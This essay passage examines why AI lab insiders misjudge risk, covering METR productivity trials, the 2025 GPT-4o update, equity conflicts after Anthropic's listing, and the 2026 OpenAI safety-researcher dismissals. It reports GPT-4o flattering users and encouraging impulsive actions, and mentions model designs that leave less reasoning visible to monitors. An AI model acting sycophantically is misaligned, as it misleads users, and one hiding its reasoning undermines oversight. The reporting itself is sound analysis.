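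NASA loosened its rules for the engines in a similar way. Under the original standard, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts. For one set of turbine blades, it then dropped the factor of two and set the limit at 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, the point at which inspectors had first found cracks. Finally, some argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Each step had a reason, and Feynman accepted that the last argument might be correct, but he objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough for that definition to be safe.

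The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of early missions. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed its main causes. It fell substantially only after major events, such as the two fatal accidents, revealed those causes. An internal NASA study of the same history put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the Challenger disaster, according to a news report reproduced on collectSPACE, a site for space enthusiasts.

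Flight results alone could not have settled who was right. A first loss on exactly the 25th flight is nearly 800 times as likely if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in 100,000, which is strong evidence against the managers' estimate. But it is about equally likely at 1 in 100 and at the rates NASA calculated later. Those later rates depend on a model built with hindsight, and they imply that NASA had only about a 7% chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss. Before the accident, the 24 successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk would usually have survived that many flights too.

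Feynman also found a group inside NASA that had avoided these problems. The shuttle's software developers handed their work to an independent team, which took an adversarial attitude and tested the program as a customer would. The organisation treated any error found at that stage as very serious and traced its origin. This had happened only about six times. Both teams were insiders, so an organisation can correct for familiarity without bringing in outsiders. But the arrangement was vulnerable, as managers had recently suggested cutting back the expensive tests.

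### Misjudging AI while using it

Most software developers have no financial stake in whether AI tools work well, so they are a useful test of how well people judge AI when they don't stand to gain financially. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

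Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Hours of direct experience had reduced their error from 43 percentage points to 39.

People outside the trial made worse predictions than those in it. Becker and colleagues gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the study and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%, so both groups missed by nearly 60 percentage points. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading labs, so this isn't a clean comparison between lab staff and everyone else, but it does show that people who weren't immersed in the work also overestimated AI tools.

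The developers did know their own work. Their time forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. Tacit knowledge may even have contributed to the overall slowdown. Developers said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of their projects, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. They misjudged how their speed with AI compared with their speed without it, which they couldn't observe directly because nobody can do the same task for the first time both ways. Lab employees face the same problem when they estimate research acceleration, which is how much using AI speeds up a lab's own AI development.

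METR's later work changed part of this result. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, because the experiment missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some keen users of AI declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

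Self-selection made the second experiment's measurement unreliable, and METR calls the new data very weak evidence of how much things had improved. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is no longer a good guide to how AI tools affect developers' speed. The second experiment still gives no reason to withdraw the separate finding that developers misjudged that effect, though this finding rests on 16 people. The confidence interval for the original slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and even at 2% the developers' belief afterwards would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

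Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value and speed of their work. The median answer for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, and the median for speed was 3 times. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as an elaborate dashboard for a minor dataset. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check public output for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

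METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly favors the view that this made their answers more accurate. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less suited to their work. If METR's preferred explanation is right, people can learn to distrust an impression that their experience keeps reinforcing, but they need measurements to do so.

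Inside AI companies, METR suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may have a more grounded view than individual staff of what AI tools contribute. At NASA, managers had worse judgement than engineers, who could see problems such as a cracked turbine blade that the managers never saw. But a developer can't observe how long a task would have taken without AI, and someone who compares many projects might have a better idea.

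### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had mixed evidence about a new version of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Its standard tests generally looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked the update, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and has said that the release was "the wrong call".

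The testers had noticed a real problem but hadn't identified it. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The relevant knowledge was scattered across the company, and the people deciding on the release heard only of a vague unease, which they had to weigh against favourable numbers.

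Willison (2025), a software developer outside OpenAI who read its account, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the vibe checks. This fits the certainty trough, because the people who had handled the model were less sure of it than those who relied on the metrics. Users are neither clearly insiders nor clearly outsiders. Their responses in the trial helped to mislead OpenAI, and a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's misbehavior. After the full release, their feedback helped OpenAI recognize the problem within two days.

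It is harder to judge how much weight the testers' unease deserved before the release. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. The comment that something felt slightly off should have stopped the release if testers had never made it before, but it carried little information if they made it about most updates. OpenAI's account doesn't include what testers said about the earlier ones. The company has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. An outsider would need the testers' notes on all the releases, including those that went well, to check whether those signals are reliable.

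## Conflicts of interest among lab staff

The staff who tested GPT-4o before its release worked for the company that wanted to release it, and OpenAI, like other labs, pays its employees partly in equity. That gave them a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected what they said about the model.

### What counts as a conflict

Medicine offers a useful definition of a conflict of interest. In 2009 a US Institute of Medicine committee studying doctors' ties to drug companies used the term "primary interest" for the purpose of a professional role, such as caring for patients or doing sound research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that put someone at risk of giving a secondary interest too much weight in a judgement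 about the primary one. For somebody who assesses risk at a lab, the primary interest is an accurate account of the danger.

A conflict of interest is defined by a person's situation, not her behaviour, so showing that someone has one doesn't show that she is wrong. It differs from corruption: an assessor who believes that a model is dangerous and approves it anyway to protect her shares is corrupt. It also differs from bias, which is an error that leans one way, whatever its cause. The developers in METR's trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, although most had nothing to gain from the answer. Two people with no stake and no bias can also disagree, because the evidence is thin or because they weigh harms differently.

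Some conflicts are between two duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose board must balance shareholders' interests with a social mission, as HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains. A director who weighs a delay for safety against returns to shareholders has what the committee called a conflict of obligation, and if she owns shares herself, she also has a conflict of interest.

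Scholars disagree about whether strong beliefs count as conflicts of interest. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, defends the older legal definition, under which a person has a conflict when she is obliged to serve someone or perform a role and has incentives or divided loyalties that encourage her to breach that obligation. He objects that if intellectual commitments count too, every possible source of bias becomes a conflict of interest and the term stops being useful. Under his definition, an employee's shares, salary and friendships can all create conflicts, but her belief in the company's mission can't. His definition seems better, as long as nobody concludes from it that beliefs bias people less than money does.

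People with conflicts of interest often ask others to judge their decisions rather than their interests. On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but the National Academies chapter gives two reasons why conflict-of-interest policies don't rely on such assurances. The first is that outsiders can rarely establish someone's motives. The second, which is particularly strong when the damage could be catastrophic, is that people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred.

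### Equity after the listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its private valuation had already neared $1 trillion, more than OpenAI's, according to *Anthropic files for IPO* (Tom's Hardware). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) puts the company's value at the end of the first day at $1.27 trillion, while *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts it at $1.76 trillion. The higher figure probably includes employees' options and unvested shares. By 28 November the value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

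According to Cameron, employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion units of other equity. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the total at $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Early staff raise that average. Estimates from a marketplace for private shares, reported in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, suggest that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and nearly 600 more than $100 million, which would make the median somewhat more than $10 million. The company's filing doesn't disclose individual holdings, so readers of its risk reports can't tell how much the people who produced them stand to lose.

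Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and Fore reports that another 35% becomes eligible after the company's 2026 earnings. Most of their wealth therefore still depends on the share price. If an employee holds $10 million in shares and delaying a model would take 5% off the price, the delay would cost her $500,000. Base salaries for staff software engineers at Anthropic run from $350,000 to $850,000, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, so the loss could exceed a year's salary.

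Equity gives employees a financial incentive to judge that a model is safe enough to release and that its safeguards work. But because investors pay for powerful models, employees with equity can also gain if people believe the company's AI is extraordinarily capable, even alarmingly so. A lab's claim that its model could do frightening things is therefore not necessarily an admission against interest, though a claim that the company can't control the model and should stop using it would be much closer to one.

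Shares can also carry votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect Anthropic's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Dissolving the trust would require the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR, in a report carried by HeadTopics, that the founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over an important safety decision. Employees could therefore help decide a dispute whose outcome affects their own wealth.

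### Careers, colleagues, the mission and rivals

An employee's salary gives her a reason to stay on good terms with her managers, even if she owns no shares. If they want to release a model, that pressure lowers her estimate of the risk. If her job is to find problems, though, her standing may depend on finding some, which raises her estimate. Leaving is also expensive. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* quotes an observer who said that very few staff had left Anthropic, because they understood what they might give up.

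Loyalty to colleagues can bias a researcher's judgement even when pay is not at stake. A researcher who calls a safeguard inadequate is usually criticising a colleague who built it. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for highly capable AI, said he left in October 2024 partly to be less biased. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that he was sure his work had contained some bias despite his efforts. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry, given the financial conflicts. Resigning ended his salary and his daily contact with colleagues, but also his access to OpenAI's unreleased models. He later led the work on independent auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

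Belief in a lab's mission affects how its staff judge different risks. Many people at Anthropic think that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which raises their estimate of the danger from AI in general. They may also think the world is safer if Anthropic builds it before someone less careful does, which makes the company's next model look less dangerous, or at least like a risk worth taking. The Week's *Anthropic* reports a former employee's account that many colleagues think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. Former employees told a columnist in NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* that the company's view on existential risk was hard to contradict. These accounts are second-hand, and people who have left may not be typical.

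Competition strengthens the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Anthropic's filing for its public offering. He says the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. An employee who concluded that this was too dangerous would be rejecting the plan her shares depend on. Rivalry probably also leads staff to see other companies' models as more dangerous and more advanced than they are, since both beliefs are reasons to keep going.

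### How honest people are swayed

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), by Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, tries to explain why professional auditors had approved misleading company accounts. Auditors depended on fees from the companies they audited, often sold them consulting as well, and sometimes went to work for them. Moore and his co-authors doubted that deliberate corruption was the main reason. They described a process they called moral seduction, in which the pressures build up gradually, each small concession looks defensible, and the auditor doesn't notice how far her standards have moved. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, except that the auditor's interests predict which way her standards will drift. The paper is a theoretical argument that draws on earlier experiments, so it doesn't measure how common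 the problem was.

A lab's risk assessors resemble these auditors in some respects. The company they assess chooses them, pays them and can replace them. Their hardest questions are also ambiguous. An assessor has little room to interpret a count, such as a safeguard stopping 940 of 1,000 attacks, but much more in judging whether the evidence supports calling a catastrophe "very unlikely". There, an assessor can lean towards the convenient answer without stating anything false.

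According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe something when they want to believe it, and whether the evidence forces them to when they don't. Someone who does this may work hard on both questions and sincerely think she has been fair.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed in 1995 that having a stake in an outcome can distort how people read evidence. They gave pairs of participants the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, both privately predicted the judge's award and earned a bonus if they came close. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, plaintiffs predicted about $18,600 more than defendants on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles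 only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

The bonus for accuracy didn't remove the bias, and much of the bias seems to have arisen while participants were reading. That makes an opinion formed before joining a lab valuable, though it will go out of date. In a follow-up experiment, telling participants about the bias did little to reduce it, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case shrank the gap considerably. The stakes were a few dollars and the roles lasted an afternoon. Lab employees have far more money involved, but they also have professional reputations and may have to live with the consequences of being wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

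An exchange about Anthropic shows how hard it is to check oneself for this bias. Commenting on a new hire's announcement that he was joining the company, an employee with equity wrote that they hardly ever thought about it when arguing internally for commercially costly choices. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take the claim on trust, but thought that friends, status and a fear of hurting people's feelings were much bigger sources of bias. That may be true, but the experiments suggest that people can't tell by introspection.

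### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a conflict is the usual remedy because it is easy. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure by asking participants to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. These estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but they received suggestions from advisers who could examine it closely. When the researchers paid advisers for the accuracy of the estimates, the average suggestion was about $16. When they paid advisers more for higher estimates, it was about $20. When they also told the estimators about this incentive, the average suggestion rose to about $24.

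When advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, the estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than they did without the disclosure. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. They may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

Disclosure can work better when advisers are able to avoid the conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, having to disclose it led more of them to refuse it. Publishing what a lab's risk assessors own might do more good by prompting the lab to change how it pays them than by helping readers adjust for bias.

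Even a clear, specific disclosure can leave readers unsure which way to correct for a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky led the funder Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic in 2025. His 2024 paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* argued that companies should commit in advance to precautions that apply when their models reach certain capabilities. It disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But both companies had already published commitments of this type, and stricter ones might have either cost them money or helped them avoid harsher laws.

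### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has the best data on whether sponsors' interests go along with favourable findings. The 2017 version of a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as independent ones (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

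The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results. Yet the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Any bias probably came from elsewhere, such as the choice of questions, doses and comparison drugs, or from unpublished results. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues found that when makers of antipsychotic drugs sponsored direct comparisons with competitors, 90% of the trials favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which company sponsored them.

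The association doesn't prove that sponsorship causes bias, as the National Academies report on conflicts of interest points out. The cause affects how far a favourable result can be trusted, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent studies give favourable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A drug with a favourable result then has an 80% chance of working. Suppose also that sponsored studies give favourable results 1.27 times as often. If that is because they give favourable results to more drugs that don't work, the chance falls to 63%. If it is because companies pay for trials of drugs that are more likely to work, the chance rises to 91%.

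The comparison with AI holds best for choices a lab makes before anybody sees a result, such as which dangers to test for, how hard to look for them and what counts as a pass. A reviewer who checks only whether the lab ran its tests correctly could miss the bias, as quality checks seem to have missed it in drug trials. But nobody has a large set of comparable risk reports by independent authors, so labs have no equivalent of the 1.27 figure. Drug trials also measure outcomes in patients, while a risk report often relies on arguments about something that hasn't happened.

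The review's findings on harm are the closest match to AI safety, but they are also its weakest. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but this estimate comes from only four papers, and its confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is compatible with a large bias or none. The drug evidence is a good reason to expect a lab's assessments to lean in its favour, but it doesn't show how much to correct them.

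### Cash or shares for people who evaluate risk

If staff with equity could lose money by raising safety concerns, a lab could pay its risk evaluators in cash instead. They are a small part of the staff, so a large company could probably afford it. But the lab would have to decide who belongs to this group, and whether to include executives, who often have the final say over a release and own the most shares.

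Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, prompted a detailed argument about conflicts of interest when he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and said he believed no company had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. He joined because he thought he could help and that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

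The first objection in the comments was that someone evaluating Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith accepted that this was a real conflict, which might bias his beliefs or give him a reason to put his own interests ahead of the world's. He decided to take the equity for now and to reconsider as he learned more about his role. He wanted to donate some of the money, but also mentioned security, his family and freedom in his later career. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value.

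Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict, because an employee with no selfish motive can still have a strong reason to want the company to do well. According to Mint, Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and those hired before 17 May 2024 get a three-to-one match on up to half of their vested shares. If the match follows the share price, a fall that reduces such an employee's own donation by $1 million reduces the total for her chosen charities by $4 million. The employee who defended holding equity argued in the comments on Carlsmith's post that refusing one's own shares would hardly change an altruistic person's interest in the company's success, because colleagues planned to give far larger sums to similar causes. This weakens the case that paying assessors in cash instead of shares would make them impartial.

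The main argument for staff holding equity is that it makes their warnings more credible. Someone who says "stop" when stopping would cost them several million dollars probably believes it. Colleagues may also be more willing to listen to someone who will lose money alongside them. One commenter doubted that equity would make warnings more credible outside the company, because the public often can't tell what is in the company's interest and tends to assume that talk of danger is good for business.

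Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five is dangerous, and that holding equity in the lab makes an assessor less willing to warn, particularly when her evidence is weak.

| | Assessor paid in cash | Assessor paid in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about a dangerous model | 80% | 40% |
| Warns about a safe model | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 50% | 71% |
| Chance of danger after no warning | 6% | 14% |

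The shareholder's warning is stronger evidence of danger, but her silence is less reassuring, because she misses 60% of the dangerous models and the assessor paid in cash misses 20%. Which arrangement is safer depends on how high the chance of danger must be before the company delays a model. If the threshold is 40%, the assessor paid in cash catches twice as many dangerous models. If it is 60%, that assessor's warnings never stop a release, while the shareholder's stop 40% of the dangerous ones. Defenders of equity are in effect assuming a high threshold. Lowering it seems better than relying on an assessor's willingness to lose a fortune.

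Carlsmith notes that paying only safety staff in cash also gives people who care about both safety and money a reason to work on making models stronger instead, if the cash is worth less than the shares their colleagues receive. The lab would find it hard to match the value of those shares in advance because their price may rise enormously.

### Whether fear of the technology protects against bias

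Many safety staff joined the labs because AI frightened them. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan reports, and the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. A defender of insiders could argue that this fear offsets their financial interest. Anthropic also asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to the Free Press Journal, but candidates presumably know which answer the company hopes for.

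Some of Anthropic's actions support the defence. The company refused when the Trump administration wanted it to remove guardrails, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon then deemed it a supply chain risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticises the company, credits it with taking bold stands at substantial cost. People who cared only about the share price would probably have made some of these decisions differently.

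But the defence fits early staff much better than the company as a whole. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four in five had joined since 2024. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Fearing AI is also different from distrusting one's employer. In the months before the listing, several prominent people in AI safety who shared many of Anthropic's fears about the technology broke with the company and came to see it as a threat. Its employees may know something reassuring that these critics don't, or their ties to the company may have affected their judgment. People who fear AI can either trust or distrust Anthropic, so that fear can't do much to protect anyone from bias about the company.

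Fear of AI can even become a reason to keep building it. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is that somebody else may build it anyway, and he warns that people can misuse this argument. The more dangerous an employee thinks a rival's AI would be, the easier it is for her to accept a risk from her own company's AI. Carlsmith is also wary of plans that depend on Anthropic acting well when doing so would cripple its business.

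A better test would compare what employees believed before they joined with what they believe after several years of holding equity. Few people have written down their views in enough detail, but Carlsmith has published long essays on the risk from AI, and he wrote in his announcement that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought the typical Anthropic employee was. He declined to promise that his views wouldn't move towards those of his colleagues, since he might learn something that justified the change. If his views do move, readers will need to see the evidence that persuaded him in order to judge whether the change came from learning or from bias.

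## What employees are free to say

Carlsmith published his doubts about Anthropic on the day he announced he was joining it. Other lab employees have had to consider whether similar statements would breach a contract, fail a publication review or get them fired. These restraints can mislead the public even if no employee lies, because outsiders hear only the statements that employees are allowed and willing to make.

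### What each restraint filters out

A confidentiality agreement bars staff from revealing information that the company treats as secret, which mostly keeps them from giving details. An employee may be able to say that she worries about how well her lab can monitor its models, but not which design worries her or what the tests showed. Outsiders then have to weigh her general concern against precise figures that the company chose to disclose. The agreement can also hide good news, since an engineer who knows that a critic's fear is unfounded may not be allowed to share the evidence.

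According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained in July 2024 that OpenAI's terms appeared to make staff ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to block such reports.

Labs also review research before their staff publish it. A review can catch trade secrets and dangerous details, but it can also block findings that are merely unwelcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. When he left, Brundage also complained of tightening limits on publishing. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) reports that the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September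 2025, wrote in a farewell message that rigorous analysis was increasingly in tension with promoting the company. All three had decided to leave, so they may be more critical than the colleagues who stayed. If they are right, each published paper can be accurate while the published research as a whole is too favourable, as happens when drug trials with poor results go unpublished.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if it is true and reveals no secrets, but it leaves people free to praise. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign one for life or risk losing vested equity, which they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI withdrew the terms in May 2024 after press coverage. In a statement that appears in Portfolio's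 *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024), the company said it had never taken vested equity from anyone who refused to sign, but the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. OpenAI also released former staff from their existing agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Non-disparagement agreements do particular damage because they bind people who have recent inside knowledge and no longer need the company's approval.

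Fear of dismissal can keep employees quiet even without a written ban. Most OpenAI staff are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without showing cause, and they could lose large future payouts. Sayidali and her co-authors recount that in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Her former colleagues probably can't tell who is right, but they still have to decide how much to say.

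Other employees keep quiet because they want to stay influential. Someone who thinks she can do the most good by advising on releases has a reason to object privately, and only when it matters most. One lab insider expected official complaints to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Call on AI companies* (2025). Working quietly may well be the best way to change a decision, but outsiders can't tell an employee who does this from one who has no objection.

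Employees' public statements can misrepresent opinion inside a lab, even if every statement is sincere, when worried employees speak less often than satisfied ones. Suppose that 100 employees examine a safeguard, and 60 find it adequate while 40 don't. If half of the satisfied employees speak publicly but only a tenth of the worried ones do, outsiders hear 30 favourable opinions and 4 unfavourable ones. The favourable share is then 88% in public, compared with 60% among the employees. Outsiders can't calculate the true split because they don't know how often each group speaks.

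Silence is also hard to interpret. Suppose 20 employees know about a serious problem. If each has a 10% chance of going public, independently of the others, there is a 12% chance that none of them will. If each has a 1% chance, that chance rises to 82%. Silence from a lab's staff is therefore reassuring only if they feel fairly free to talk. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because one dismissal can make everybody more cautious.

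### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Before joining the company, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wang coined "pacing", the term behind the employees' statement in July.

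OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company's research leaders said in a note that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

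Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

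Wang's case doesn't fit that explanation. She says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the access was left over from earlier work, and she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

A Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported much of the background. That summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for labs to avoid new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says he had the company's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and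 removed OpenAI's secrets before sharing it. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the Hugging Face logs, so Korbak was also writing to him, on OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and all three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside.

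OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for this purpose, and that using it wasn't the only reason it dismissed the three researchers. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. In its public statements that October, OpenAI didn't specify what information it believed the three had mishandled, so outsiders couldn't check either account. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi was sceptical because of the company's record, but accepted that it might have legal and ethical reasons not to explain. That record includes OpenAI's April 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, which Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

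Both accounts of the 2026 dismissals could be partly true. A company can have a real rule, find that a troublesome employee broke it, and punish her more harshly than it would someone else. The best test would be how OpenAI treated less outspoken staff who also used Signal with outsiders. The investigators also questioned other employees, so the company may have the evidence to make that comparison.

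The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators. The company didn't stop altogether, since it made agreements with four assessors in November. It is harder to tell whether staff became less willing to talk. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and he is a party to the dispute, but current employees who feel that way are unlikely to confirm it in public.

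The dismissals could frighten staff even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. Colleagues who don't know exactly what they did wrong have to stay well away from anything similar, including contact that the company would have allowed. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's leadership asking it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic did something like this in October, when it told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories. The rule is clear, but the exceptions include model architectures, and so cover the designs that had worried Balesni and Korbak.

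### The case for confidentiality

Secrecy protects labs from rivals and attackers, and it can also slow the spread of designs that make models harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report about Astra "confused" but worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a lab's competitors learn that such a design works, they may feel they have to use it too.

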